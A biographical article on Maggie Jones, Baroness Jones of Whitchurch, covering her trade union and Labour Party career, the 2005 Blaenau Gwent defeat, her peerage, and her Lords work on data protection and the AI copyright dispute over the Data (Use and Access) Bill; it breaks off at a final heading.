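# Maggie Jones, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch: a career in trade unions, Labour politics and government

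## Union official, party officer and defeated candidate, 1979 to 2006

Margaret "Maggie" Jones, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch (born Cardiff, 22 May 1955), is a British Labour politician and former trade union official who has sat in the House of Lords since 2006. Before that she was policy director of the union UNISON, chaired Labour's ruling committee and, in 2005, stood unsuccessfully in one of the party's safest seats. In the Lords she spoke for Labour in opposition on subjects from culture to farming. From 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025 she was a junior minister in both the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handles policy on AI and data, and the Department for Business and Trade. Since April 2026 she has chaired Acas, the public body that helps settle workplace disputes.

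The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. It revises bills and questions ministers, but the elected House of Commons can override it in most cases. Most members are life peers, who hold their seats for life but do not pass their titles on to their children. Party leaders nominate many of them, and the prime minister decides how many.

The frontbench consists of those who speak officially for the government or for an opposition party. The head of a government department and most of its junior ministers usually sit in the Commons, and often only one of its ministers sits in the Lords. That minister has to answer in the Lords for everything the department does, including subjects that a colleague in the Commons runs day to day, and often steers the department's bills through the House. Jones did this for two departments. She was also a Baroness in Waiting, a court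 title that in practice belongs to a government whip, who helps organise the party's votes.

Ministers accept collective responsibility, under which they must defend agreed government policy in public or resign. Opposition spokespersons follow a looser version of this rule. Jones's frontbench statements are therefore good evidence of what her government or party had decided, but much weaker evidence of her own views.

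### UNISON and Labour's ruling committee

Jones took a sociology degree at the University of Sussex and in 1979 became a regional official of the National Union of Public Employees (NUPE), which organised mainly low-paid staff in hospitals, schools and councils. In 1993 NUPE merged with two other public service unions to form UNISON. She was UNISON's director of policy and public affairs from 1994 to 2006, according to the government's biography of her and a UK Parliament source, both titled *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*.

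A post with that title normally covers a union's research, its submissions to government and its dealings with politicians and the press. Neither official biography describes the job beyond its title, and there is little record of what Jones herself argued in it. According to biographical summaries, she fought low pay and discrimination at work and campaigned on housing and the environment. She was at one time a trustee of the housing charity Shelter. UNISON itself campaigned for a statutory minimum wage, which Tony Blair's government introduced in 1999, and against private finance for hospitals, which the same government expanded. It is unclear how much of either campaign was Jones's work.

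While working as a union official, Jones also sat on Labour's National Executive Committee (NEC), which runs the party between its annual conferences. She held one of the seats reserved for affiliated unions from 1993 to 2005 and chaired the committee from 2000 to 2001. The chair presides over NEC meetings and the party conference but does not lead the party. Ann Black's *Yearly Archives* (2000), a collection of reports by a fellow committee member, describes Jones chairing the meeting on 28 November 2000 and stressing the "absolute priority" of the coming general election. The disputed presidential count in Florida, then under way, served at the meeting as a reminder that every vote counts.

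After winning the general election of June 2001, during Jones's year in the chair, Blair gave Charles Clarke the very similar title of party chairman, with a seat in the Cabinet as Minister without Portfolio and a salary from the Labour Party. Some accounts wrongly date the appointment to 2000. The Independent's *New Labour chairman to dispel 'control freak' image* called it the first time Labour had had a "Tory-style party chairman in the Cabinet". Critics objected that under the party's rule book a member of the NEC chairs both the committee and the conference. Some unions threatened a row at that autumn's conference in Brighton, and Paul Flynn, the Labour MP for Newport West, questioned whether Blair had the right to make the appointment. Clarke replied that he and Jones had no dispute about his role, but he was trying to head off a rebellion, and his statement does not establish what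 Jones thought. In practice the two jobs were different. Clarke was the prime minister's appointee, charged with dealing with MPs, councillors, unions and members, while Jones chaired the committee to which the rule book gave authority.

For much of her time on the NEC, she and Blair also co-convened the Joint Policy Committee, which steered the National Policy Forum. In the forum, ministers, unions and local members drew up the policy documents on which Labour based its manifesto. Ann Black describes the July 2000 meeting that finalised six of these documents, on subjects from the economy to democracy and citizenship.

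The party's left disliked the arrangement. Left Futures (2016), a website of that wing, described the Joint Policy Committee as designed to minimise the NEC's role in policy. It also accused the leadership of controlling the agendas of policy commissions and of striking separate deals with the unions, which then had to vote down proposals from local parties. These are an opponent's charges, made years later, about the system rather than Jones's conduct within it, but they explain why views of her position varied across the party. She was a union representative with an unusually direct part in policy, and she also worked with the leadership to run a process that many local activists thought the leadership had rigged.

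### All-women shortlists and Blaenau Gwent

Blaenau Gwent is a former steel and mining district in the South Wales valleys, with Ebbw Vale at its centre. Aneurin Bevan, who founded the National Health Service, and Michael Foot, a later Labour leader, had both represented the area. In 2001 Labour won the seat with 72 per cent of the vote and a majority of 19,313. *Peter Law*, an obituary by Meic Stephens in The Independent, ranks it as the safest Labour seat in Wales and the fifth safest in Britain. When its MP, Llew Smith, announced his retirement, whoever won the Labour nomination could expect to succeed him.

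The party decided that the nominee would be a woman. With an all-women shortlist, local members still choose their candidate, but only from among women. Labour adopted these shortlists in 1993 and used them to select candidates for the next general election until 1996, when an industrial tribunal ruled that they broke the Sex Discrimination Act. Candidates already selected kept their places. Cutts and Widdop, in *Was Labour Penalised where it Stood All Women Shortlist Candidates?*, count 38 of them, of whom 35 won in 1997, when 101 Labour women were elected. In 2001, when Labour won another landslide without the shortlists, the number fell to 95. Parliament changed the law in 2002 to let parties use them again, and Labour set a target of 35 per cent women among its MPs.

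Supporters of the rule pointed to Wales. At the time of the Blaenau Gwent selection, only four of Labour's 34 Welsh MPs were women, according to Ann Black's *NEC Meeting, 24 May 2005* (2005). LabourList's *Cynon Valley* (2014) calculated that women made up 8 per cent of all the MPs elected in Britain between 1918 and 2013, and 5 per cent of those elected in Wales. A safe seat may fall vacant once in twenty years. If local parties fill each vacancy with the best-known local politician, who is usually a man, the balance hardly changes. For that reason, advocates such as Corria (2014), in *Why are all-women shortlists essential to increasing female representation in politics?*, defended using the lists in Welsh seats that Labour expected to hold. Applying the rule only where the party was likely to lose would have produced more women candidates but few more women MPs.

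The NEC had decided that at least half of the vacancies declared by December 2002 should have all-women shortlists. Jones was a member of the NEC when it made this rule, and she won her nomination under it. The selection took place in December 2003, and eight of the twelve members of the local party's executive resigned in protest. Smith, the outgoing MP, also condemned the selection method.

Newspapers often described Jones as an outsider whom party headquarters in London had imposed on the seat. Black disputes this, arguing that local members could have picked a woman from anywhere in Britain and chose Jones. That answers the charge that headquarters picked Jones by name, but not the main local objection, that headquarters had decided who could apply.

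Black also thought the party's inconsistency had made things worse. The second half of the NEC's decision said that all seats where an MP retired late should use all-women shortlists, barring exceptional circumstances. Labour did not carry this out, and the proportion of open selections rose slightly towards the end. Dai Davies, one of the leaders of the revolt, made the same complaint. Berry's *Resistance to all-women shortlists in South Wales* quotes him as saying that the rebels were "never against women in politics", and that the open selection in the seat where Ed Balls stood "really put the nail in the coffin". Balls had been a close adviser to the chancellor, Gordon Brown. To members in Ebbw Vale, it looked as though the party applied the rule to them but not to the well connected.

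The man most obviously shut out was Peter Law, who had joined Labour in 1963 and represented Blaenau Gwent in the Welsh Assembly, the devolved legislature in Cardiff. He had served in the first Assembly cabinet until Labour dropped him to make room for a coalition with the Liberal Democrats in 2000, and he had voted against the Welsh government several times since. Sources disagree about whether he stood out of principle or frustration. Berry finds it plausible that Law saw a long-awaited chance of a Westminster seat taken away, but accepts that Law shared the grievances he campaigned on. The obituary in The Independent denies that ambition drove him and attributes his candidacy to "gross interference" by party headquarters. He could easily have had both motives, and the votes he received don't show which mattered more to him.

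By early 2005 Law was openly preparing to stand as an independent. The news report *Power struggle beckons in Welsh Assembly* noted that his departure would leave Labour with 29 of the Assembly's 60 seats. Jones said in February that he would be "very foolish" to run against her, and called the constituency "solidly Labour".

Accounts differ on whether Law resigned from the party or was expelled. According to a campaign report in The Independent, Labour expelled him for his protest over the shortlist, but the newspaper's obituary places the expulsion immediately after the election. Labour's procedure may explain some of the confusion, because it treats members who back a rival candidate as having excluded themselves. Black reports that the party applied this procedure to 20 people who had signed Law's nomination papers or acted for him in the campaign.

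Law fought the election while recovering from surgery for a brain tumour. On 5 May 2005 he won by 9,121 votes on a turnout of 66.1 per cent. UK Parliament's *2005 General Election* gives him 20,505 votes to 11,384 for Jones, with the Liberal Democrat third on 1,511. "This is what you get when you don't listen to people," Law told Labour supporters at the count.

*Blaenau Gwent By-Election* (James, Jones and Lewis, 2006), compiled for the Welsh Assembly, gives the shares of the vote before and after. These show how far the result reached beyond Labour's supporters.

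| Share of the vote in Blaenau Gwent (%) | 2001 | 2005 | By-election, June 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 72.0 | 32.3 | 37.0 |
| Independent (Law, then Davies) | – | 58.2 | 46.2 |
| Plaid Cymru | 11.2 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Liberal Democrat | 9.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Conservative | 7.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Turnout | 59.0 | 66.1 | 51.7 |

Labour's share fell by almost 40 points. The other three parties' combined share fell from 28 per cent to 9, so about a third of Law's share corresponds to losses by parties that had no stake in how Labour chose its candidates. Vote shares cannot be used to trace individual voters, and some of Law's may not have voted at all in 2001. Still, a popular local politician with a real chance of beating the government is a more plausible reason for a Conservative or Plaid Cymru supporter to switch than a quarrel over Labour's selection rules. Berry also cites grievances over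 the war in Iraq, the privatisation of public services, the decline of manufacturing and a party leadership that members found heavy-handed. Jones was an awkward candidate in these circumstances because she had chaired the national party's executive and, in Berry's words, "certainly had insider status with the party leadership."

The Blaenau Gwent result alone cannot show whether voters were rejecting all-women shortlists, because the rebel candidate there already represented the same voters in the Welsh Assembly. Labour stood 30 candidates from all-women shortlists in 2005, and 23 of them won. Six of the seven defeats came in seats where the MP had retired late, and the losses were among the most vulnerable of the shortlist seats. Some analysts read the pattern as a sign of wider discontent. *'This is what happens when you don't listen'* (2008), an article by David Cutts and colleagues that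 took its title from Law's victory line, tested this idea and found no significant penalty for the shortlists themselves. It found that the candidates were hurt by being new and lacking the personal vote that a sitting MP builds up.

Cutts and Widdop repeated the analysis for 2010, when Labour had 64 such candidates and 35 of them lost. Once they allowed for each seat's previous vote and whether Labour already held it, women from all-women shortlists did no worse than other new Labour candidates. In *All-Women Shortlists*, Nugent and Krook (2016) examined nine common criticisms of the policy, including claims that it loses votes and selects weaker candidates, and concluded that none was justified.

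These studies make it unlikely that voters across the country were punishing Labour for the rule. They are little help in judging the complaint in Blaenau Gwent, which was about who had the right to decide and whether the party treated its branches alike. A policy can lose a party no votes on average and still go badly wrong where members feel singled out. Labour seems to have reached the same conclusion. Peter Hain, the Welsh secretary, apologised for the imposition after Law died in April 2006, and before the 2010 election the party decided not to use all-women shortlists in two similar Welsh strongholds, Pontypridd and Islwyn.

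For the by-elections of 29 June 2006, Labour dropped the all-women shortlist and put up a man, Owen Smith, for the Westminster seat, but still failed to win it back. He lost to Dai Davies by 2,484 votes, and Law's widow, Trish, won the Assembly seat with just over half the vote. Sympathy for Law and lingering anger from the year before may both have contributed, so this second defeat does not rule out the shortlist as a cause of the first.

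Labour kept using the lists for Westminster seats for more than a decade. The Week's *Labour and the end of all-women shortlists* recounts that the party stopped after lawyers warned that the lists would be unlawful now that most of its MPs were women.

### The peerage

In November 2005, six months after Jones's defeat, *The Times* published a leaked list of the parties' nominees for life peerages that included her. Law called the nomination a "poor example of patronage and power" and typical of New Labour, the name Blair's supporters had given the party under his leadership. Paul Flynn, who had challenged Clarke's appointment four years earlier, said it was "standing democracy on its head" to reward someone the electorate had so emphatically rejected.

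The leak led to the "cash for peerages" affair, because some of the other nominees had given or lent money to political parties. A long police investigation into whether anyone had sold honours ended in 2007 without charges. Investigators did not implicate Jones, and the complaint against her own peerage was about patronage rather than money.

The government announced her appointment on 10 April 2006. 4NI's *Government announces new working life peers* (2006) listed 23 new peers, including six Labour, seven Conservative and five Liberal Democrat. Parties expect "working" peers to attend regularly, vote and take on frontbench duties. The Labour group included Bill Morris, a former general secretary of the Transport and General Workers' Union, and the report identified Jones by her UNISON post. On that description she was a conventional choice, since parties often send senior union figures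 and long-serving members of their executives to the Lords, and Jones was both. Flynn objected to the timing, and her qualifications do not answer that objection, because the party gave her a seat for life in the Lords just after voters had refused her one in the Commons.

Law died on 25 April, fifteen days after the announcement. His obituary in The Independent said that the peerage had worsened the bad feeling in the constituency and "seemed to" confirm what he and Smith had alleged about the selection. The obituary includes no reply from Jones or the party. Jones took her title from Whitchurch, the part of Cardiff where she went to school. TheyWorkForYou's *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* gives 18 July 2006 as the date she entered the Lords, less than three weeks after Labour lost Blaenau Gwent for the second time.

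## Labour spokesperson in the Lords, 2006 to 2024

Jones made her maiden speech on 16 November 2006 and spent her first years in the Lords on the government backbenches, since Labour was in power until May 2010. From November 2007 she sat on the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the drafting and legal basis of regulations that ministers make under existing Acts. In 2008 she spent ten weeks on the joint committee that examined the draft Marine Bill. She later returned to both subjects, holding the environment brief for nearly seven years and often objecting to bills that let ministers rewrite the law by regulation.

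She joined the frontbench five months after Labour lost power. UK Parliament gives these dates for her posts in opposition:

| Post | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition whip | 8 October 2010 | 5 September 2011 |
| Culture, media and sport | 13 October 2010 | 13 October 2014 |
| Education | 17 October 2011 | 18 September 2015 |
| Environment, food and rural affairs | 18 September 2015 | 21 July 2022 |
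| Science, innovation and technology | 27 October 2023 | 5 July 2024 |

### The environment brief and outside posts

The environment brief grew after the 2016 Brexit vote, because much of the UK's farming and environmental law had come from the EU. Jones was on the frontbench for the two main bills that replaced it. The Agriculture Act 2020 let the government move from subsidies based largely on the area farmed to payments for public goods such as cleaner water and wildlife habitat. The Environment Act 2021 provided for legally binding targets and created a watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection.

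She also had environmental experience outside Parliament. UK Parliament's page *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* lists her as a board member of WRAP, which promotes recycling, from 2007 to 2014 and then as a trustee until 2015, the year she took the environment brief. From 2014 she was on the development committee of ClientEarth, an environmental law charity. According to the government's biography, *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*, she chaired Rothamsted Enterprises, part of the Rothamsted agricultural research institute. At various times she was an officer of all-party groups, informal bodies of MPs and peers, on farming, food waste, national parks and the timber industry.

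Most of her other posts concerned housing and complaints. She chaired the Circle 33 housing association from 2007 to 2012 and sat on the board of its parent group until 2015. From 2007 to 2014 she chaired the property arm of Ombudsman Services, which settles disputes between consumers and companies out of court, and in 2013 she joined the main board. She spent six years on the General Medical Council panel that rules on doctors' fitness to practise. She also sat on the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised on the jobs that ministers and senior officials took after leaving government.

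Jones left the frontbench in July 2022 for reasons not stated in the parliamentary record. In January 2023 she joined two Lords committees, one on the environment and climate change and the other on the horticultural sector. She left the horticulture committee on 26 October 2023, the day before she became technology spokesperson.

### Big technology firms and copyright

Within six weeks she gave Labour's closing speech in the second reading debate, on the general principles of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill. The bill would let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, write rules of conduct for firms with "strategic market status", meaning lasting dominance in a digital market. Jones expected the CMA to start with three or four firms.

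Labour supported the bill, and Jones spent most of her effort resisting changes that the Conservative government had made to it late in the Commons. One change moved challenges to fines from judicial review, in which a court asks whether the regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, to appeals on the merits, in which it can reconsider the decision itself. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*, a transcript of her speeches, shows Jones arguing that firms would gain by dragging out the litigation because they would not have to pay until it ended. She also thought that any dispute about the size of a fine would reopen the whole case.

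One of the firms likely to face the new rules had told Jones that a merits appeal was the only check on a misguided regulator. She answered that Parliament should do the checking, helped by detailed published reasons from the CMA. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the CMA, still worried about what would happen when the CMA made mistakes. Jones replied that any mistake would come earlier in the process, so an appeal against the fine would not put it right. Her objection to the government's remedy is fair, but her position leaves a firm with no way to have the earlier decision reconsidered on its merits.

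In her second reading speech she had raised consumer complaint schemes, a subject she knew from her ombudsman work. She said consumers faced a "muddled and confused" choice of schemes and some companies refused to join any. She wanted a single, compulsory scheme in each sector.

She also called for artists, publishers and broadcasters to be "paid properly and fairly" by the platforms that used their work. That led to her best-known remark of the period, made on 22 January 2024 in Grand Committee, where peers go through a bill in detail without voting. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson, had tabled Amendment 30, which would have allowed the CMA to stop firms with strategic market status from using copyright material without permission. He had AI developers particularly in mind. He argued that infringement is hard to prove because the evidence is in the infringer's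 hands or soon disappears, and that if the law required firms to ask first, the lack of a request would be initial evidence of a breach.

Jones dealt with this briefly in a long reply covering many other amendments. According to the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), she said that Clement-Jones was "tugging at all our hearts on this crucial issue" and that she did not know whether this was the right amendment in the right place. If peers could get behind a similar amendment, she said, "we would all be on the same page with him". She hoped that before the bill left the Lords they could agree wording to deliver "that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek".

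Speaking for Labour, she supported new legal protection for copyright, wanted it soon and was willing to put it in the bill under discussion, but she did not commit the party to a method. Amendment 30 would have applied only to the few firms the CMA designated, not to other AI developers, and she did not say whether a better version should rely on permission, payment or disclosure. In June 2025 Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's rights online, quoted the "long-overdue" phrase back to her but left out the doubts that preceded it, as Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records.

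Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI and intellectual property, replied that the CMA could already set fair terms, including payment terms, where misuse of copyright harmed competition. He said anything broader belonged to separate work on AI and copyright, which he called "hugely complex". The bill became law later that year without the protection Jones had hoped for.

She returned to the subject on 9 May 2024, giving more weight to what AI could offer artists. She cited the singer Randy Travis, who had released a song with AI-generated vocals, made with his consent, nearly a decade after a stroke. She said that other tools were imitating established artists without permission, and asked how ministers were involving musicians and writers in finding an answer. Camrose warned that if one country imposed rules, the AI work would move elsewhere.

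### The data bill and decisions made by computer

Her other large bill was the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, the Conservatives' attempt to loosen the data protection rules the UK had inherited from the EU. Jones was ill for its second reading on 19 December 2023, and Lord Knight opened for Labour in her place. According to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account of the debate by the campaign group Connected by Data, he said that the bill weakened "the already limited safeguards" around automated decisions, especially at work. Jones made the same argument when the committee stage began on 20 March 2024, so it was Labour's position as well as a natural one for a former union official.

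An automated decision here is one that a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, such as rejecting an application for a job or a loan. Existing law allowed significant automated decisions only in limited circumstances. Clause 14 of the bill would have allowed many more, provided that the organisation told people about the decision and let them challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. It would also have let the secretary of state add to or vary these safeguards by regulation.

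The government maintained that a power to vary safeguards could not be used to weaken them. Jones and the Lords committee that examines ministers' powers were not convinced. Jones pointed out that varying a safeguard could mean weakening it as well as strengthening it. Her Amendments 58 and 73 would have barred any regulation that reduced the protection, with Amendment 73 covering decisions in law enforcement. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 18 Debates between Viscount Camrose and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*, Camrose said that weakening the safeguards was "not the intention" and promised to keep looking for a way to meet the concern.

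Amendment 59 proposed ten "digital information principles at work", set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. Under these, employers should use algorithms "to make work better, and not for surveillance", and should assess the effects on staff in advance. Workers and their representatives should know when and why an algorithm is being used and how it works. If it may significantly affect them, the employer should consult them before and during its use. Anyone significantly affected should be able to reach a human being, have the decision reviewed and get a written explanation. Other principles covered health, training and workers' control over their own data.

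Jones called these principles "timeless" in answer to the minister's argument that automated decision-making was too new for detailed rules. But the amendment required only that the secretary of state "have regard to" the principles when making regulations about automated decisions. Employers would have had no new duty unless those regulations created one, and a worker could not have taken an employer to a tribunal for ignoring the principles.

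Some of her other proposals would have had a more direct effect. She and Clement-Jones backed Amendment 74, which would have required public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they used to process personal data, with exceptions for matters such as crime and national security. The government already had a standard for publishing these details, and the amendment would have made it compulsory.

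She also opposed changes to the risk assessments that organisations carry out before using personal data in ways that could harm people. The bill largely let each organisation decide what counted as high risk. Jones wanted the law to list high-risk uses, as the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had asked. She cited the Trades Union Congress and the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, which argued that these assessments gave workers a basis for consultation about new technology. Camrose replied that organisations knew their own circumstances best and that any list would soon be out of date. He preferred the regulator to publish examples, which would be easier to update but not binding in the same way.

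Her union background shows most clearly in her support for collective data rights. Data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals, who must use them against much larger organisations. Jones enthusiastically supported Kidron's proposal for "data communities", groups whose members could pool their rights. Kidron's example was a union that had helped Uber drivers obtain their data and find patterns of exploitation in it. Jones added that the same approach could help people using public services or applying for local grants. She also argued for letting organisations bring complaints without a named individual's authorisation, because workers might fear for their jobs if they complained themselves. Camrose said the government had found too little evidence for this change in 2021, and that the regulator could already investigate concerns raised by campaign groups.

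She supported parts of the bill. She welcomed a new board structure for the regulator, and she disagreed with Clement-Jones when he tried to remove a clause requiring people to complain to an organisation before going to the regulator. She was most critical of a power to exempt political parties from direct marketing rules. She said there was "something slightly seedy about all this" and that politicians ought to set an example in how they used voters' data.

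AI came up repeatedly, although the bill contained little about it. Jones supported Kidron's amendments on web scraping, the automated copying of online material to train language models, and said the subject should have been "a much more central focus of the Bill". She described the aim as prior permission for the use of people's data "unless there is an easily accessible opt-out mechanism", so she was prepared to accept an opt-out instead of consent, at least for personal data. She also backed giving independent researchers access to technology companies' data, an idea included in the data bill she later introduced as a minister.

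Towards the end of the committee stage, she supported new offences aimed at people who develop or use AI to create child sexual abuse images. She told peers that Labour was already working on a ban on "nudification" tools and that wider AI regulation should require "transparency and safety reports" from all leading AI developers. On 8 May 2024 she asked the government to use the bill against political deepfakes before the coming general election. Camrose answered that existing offences, including those on foreign interference and false communications, covered the use of deepfakes to influence elections.

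The Lords finished the committee stage on 24 April, as UK Parliament's *Lords concludes detailed check of Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024) reports. Report stage, when peers can vote on amendments, was due next, but Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called an election for 4 July. Bills that have not completed their passage when Parliament is dissolved are lost, so peers never voted on Jones's proposals and Camrose's offers to think again led to no changes. Four days after her shadow post ended, Jones became a minister, and she was given responsibility for the replacement bill in the Lords.

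## The Data Bill and the dispute over AI and copyright, 2024 to 2026

From 9 July 2024, Jones held the ministerial brief for the future digital economy and online safety across both her departments. DSIT's other minister in the Lords, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, held the science brief. The UK Government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety* lists disinformation, technology investment, a National Data Library and the CMA's Digital Markets Unit among Jones's responsibilities, but not copyright. She came to defend the government on copyright because she was taking the Data (Use and Access) Bill through the Lords, and peers used the bill to raise the issue.

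The government introduced the Data Bill in October 2024. Jones moved its second reading on 19 November, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) records. The bill revived much of a Conservative one that had lapsed at the election. It provided for "smart data" schemes, which let customers share the data a company holds about them with other firms, as open banking already does. It also covered digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, researchers' access to online safety data and an offence of creating sexual deepfakes. Coroners would be able to require technology companies to preserve a child's data after the child died. Jones said the bill would add £10 billion to the economy and save the NHS 140,000 hours a year. The bill did not change copyright law.

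### The copyright question

Developers train generative AI models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and generally have to copy the material to do so. In June 2025 Jones gave the government's view that anyone copying works in the UK to train a model needs a licence from the owner unless an exception applies, and that copying done abroad falls under the law of the country where it takes place. She also called the law "complex and disputed".

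On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. Ministers preferred a new exception that would let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner had opted out, so owners who did nothing would have lost existing protection. Lord Cashman, an actor and former Labour member of the European Parliament, later told peers that jobbing actors and writers could not police the internet to find out who was using their work. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, came to regret naming a preferred option because it made the government look as if it had taken a side.

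Baroness Kidron's transparency amendment would have made AI developers disclose which copyright works they used, without changing the rules on copying. She and her allies argued that the law already required a licence, but that copying was hard to prove because outsiders cannot tell what went into a model. Lord Clement-Jones repeated her phrase "what you cannot see, you cannot enforce". Once owners knew that a company had used their work, they could sue it or negotiate a fee.

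That reasoning is weaker for models trained overseas. Kidron's amendments applied to any AI service with a significant number of UK users, wherever the developer had built it. A British novelist might have learned that a company had copied her books in California, but disclosure alone would not have given her a claim under UK copyright law. The information could still have been useful in a foreign court or in negotiations.

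### Four defeats in the Lords

The Lords added a transparency regime to the bill early in 2025, and the Commons removed it. The bill then entered "ping-pong", passing between the two Houses until they agreed on one text. Kidron won four votes in just over three weeks. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) contains the amendments' wording and the voting lists, and Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that tracks parliamentary votes, gives the Commons results.

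| Lords vote | What the amendment required | For–against | Labour peers in favour | Commons response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Detailed disclosure rules, in draft within 12 months of the Act | 272–125 | 7 | Refusal on grounds of cost |
| 19 May | Simpler disclosure rules, in draft within six months of a government report | 289–118 | 18 | Refusal on grounds of cost, 195–124 |
| 2 June | A ministerial statement and a draft bill on disclosure within three months of the report | 242–116 | 7 | Refusal, 317–185 |
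| 4 June | The 2 June amendment again | 221–116 | 5 | Alternative amendments |

The 12 May version of the amendment was the most demanding. It would have required developers to publish information about the material they used at every stage, from initial training to looking up documents while answering a question. They would also have had to give copyright owners a way to identify each of their works that a developer had used, and to name the bots that collected it. Ministers would have had to provide for enforcement, including fines. Jones voted against the amendment.

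The Commons rejected it by invoking financial privilege, its right to the final say over taxes and public spending. When MPs reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money, they do not have to give any other reason. By convention, the Lords then do not insist on that amendment, though they may propose a different one. Jones later confirmed that the issue of cost arose from the part on enforcement.

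The version of 19 May dropped the provisions on bots and made enforcement optional. Developers still had to give owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which works they had used and how they had obtained them. The deadline now ran from the publication of the government's report on copyright and AI. Jones and 113 other Labour peers voted against this version too, but UK Parliament's list shows that 18 Labour peers voted for it, the largest Labour rebellion of the four. Complete Music Update's *Government should have "leapt at opportunity" to save creative industries says Kidron* (2025) noted that support for Kidron was growing.

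MPs rejected the amendment three days later, on Jones's seventieth birthday. Opening the debate, the government said that the bill "was never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright", according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. The Commons again gave cost as its only reason for the rejection. Lord Brennan, a Labour supporter of Kidron, accepted that MPs were entitled to rely on cost alone but thought the government should argue its case instead. Kidron said ministers had dismissed one version of the amendment as too comprehensive and the next as too soon.

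### Jones's case for waiting

Jones made her fullest defence on 2 June, when Kidron asked only for a statement and a draft bill. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records her argument that writing the outcome into law before studying the roughly 11,500 consultation responses would tell the people and organisations who sent them that their views were "irrelevant". She said Kyle was setting up working groups of technology and creative experts, who might also agree voluntary arrangements for the meantime. She argued that rules covering only one or two issues would not make a workable system, and that the system had to work internationally. She also told peers that the elected House had already rejected these proposals three times and that the industries wanted "certainty, not constitutional crises."

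She also offered three concessions. The bill already required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI within twelve months. Jones cut the deadline to nine months, promised a progress report if the documents were not ready after six, and extended the copyright report to cover enforcement and models trained overseas.

Kidron said she had first heard of these changes in the debate, and that they did "not add up to a real change". Most of the 11,500 responses came from creative people and companies, she said, and they would be delighted if the government acted at once. She objected most strongly to the idea that waiting was neutral. In the meantime, she said, developers were copying work without permission, and the government was refusing to give the owners a way to find out.

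Lord Forsyth, a Conservative former Cabinet minister, cited private property and a fair day's pay as his reasons for supporting Kidron. Jones had asked peers to avoid "the language of betrayal", and Forsyth replied that a minister who complains about the tone of a debate has lost the argument. Westminster Brief also reports that Cashman, who by then sat outside the party groups, told Jones that "reassurances do not, sadly, pay the rent, but royalties do." Jones had one defender on the Labour backbenches, Lord Liddle, who thought Kidron had already won because no government could now ignore her.

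Forsyth pressed Jones on why the government had not proposed a compromise if it wanted one. Lord Rooker, a former Labour minister, had said that he always sent the Lords something back during ping-pong. Jones answered that she had made compromises. These were promises she had made in a speech, and two days later she returned with amendments that would write them into the bill.

Her argument about prejudging the consultation was stronger against the May amendments than against the June one. Disclosure rules affect licensing, technical standards and the treatment of foreign models, and there was a case for settling all of these together. The June amendment would have obliged ministers to draft disclosure proposals whatever the outcome of the consultation. But they would have done so after publishing their report, and a draft bill has no legal effect until a government introduces it and Parliament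 passes it. Accepting the amendment would have done the government little harm beyond an awkward commitment.

### The threat to the bill

Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) records that the Commons rejected the draft-bill amendment on 3 June. Kidron then asked the Lords to insist on it, which they had not done with any of the earlier versions. This raised the prospect of "double insistence", in which one House insists on an amendment, the other insists on rejecting it without offering an alternative, and the bill normally falls. The Commons can eventually pass some bills without the Lords' consent, but not one that started in the Lords, as the Data Bill had.

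On 4 June Jones told peers they were choosing whether they wanted "the entire Bill to fall" if the government did not accept Kidron's amendment. She listed what the country would lose, including the measure for bereaved parents. Kidron, who had campaigned for that measure, said she resented the suggestion that she would endanger it. As Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) shows, Kidron set out three options for the Commons: accept the amendment, offer another in its place, or reject it outright and lose the bill. She promised not to press her case again, whichever option the Commons chose.

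Lord Wallace of Tankerness, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness O'Loan, an independent, both asked Jones to confirm that a vote for Kidron would not in itself kill the bill. Jones would say only that there was "a danger" of collapse if the Lords carried on. Kidron was right about the procedure, because the Lords had not insisted before and the government could avoid double insistence by offering something else. Jones was defending the constitutional principle that the unelected House should eventually give way, but she was also presenting a decision for ministers as if it belonged entirely to the Lords.

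Jones also twice referred in the debate to the primacy of the House of Lords when she meant the Commons. The first time, her own chief whip asked her to clarify, and the second time peers laughed. Lord Watson, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, asked which minister or adviser would take responsibility if the government let the bill collapse. Jones fell back on the primacy of the Commons. Some peers raised a suspicion that the government had promised American technology companies something during trade talks. Jones answered this more directly, saying there were "no side deals", according to Parallel Parliament.

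Kidron won again on 4 June, but with less support. UK Parliament lists 83 Conservatives voting with her, down from 156 on 12 May. Viscount Camrose, now the Conservative spokesman, had urged the government to accept her proposal, but said his party would not send the bill back and forth indefinitely.

The Commons chose the second of Kidron's three options and offered amendments of its own. The House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) gives the motion Jones was to move on 11 June, for peers to drop the draft bill and accept those amendments instead. The Data Bill became law on 19 June without any duty on AI developers to disclose what they had used.

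### Whether Labour had changed its position

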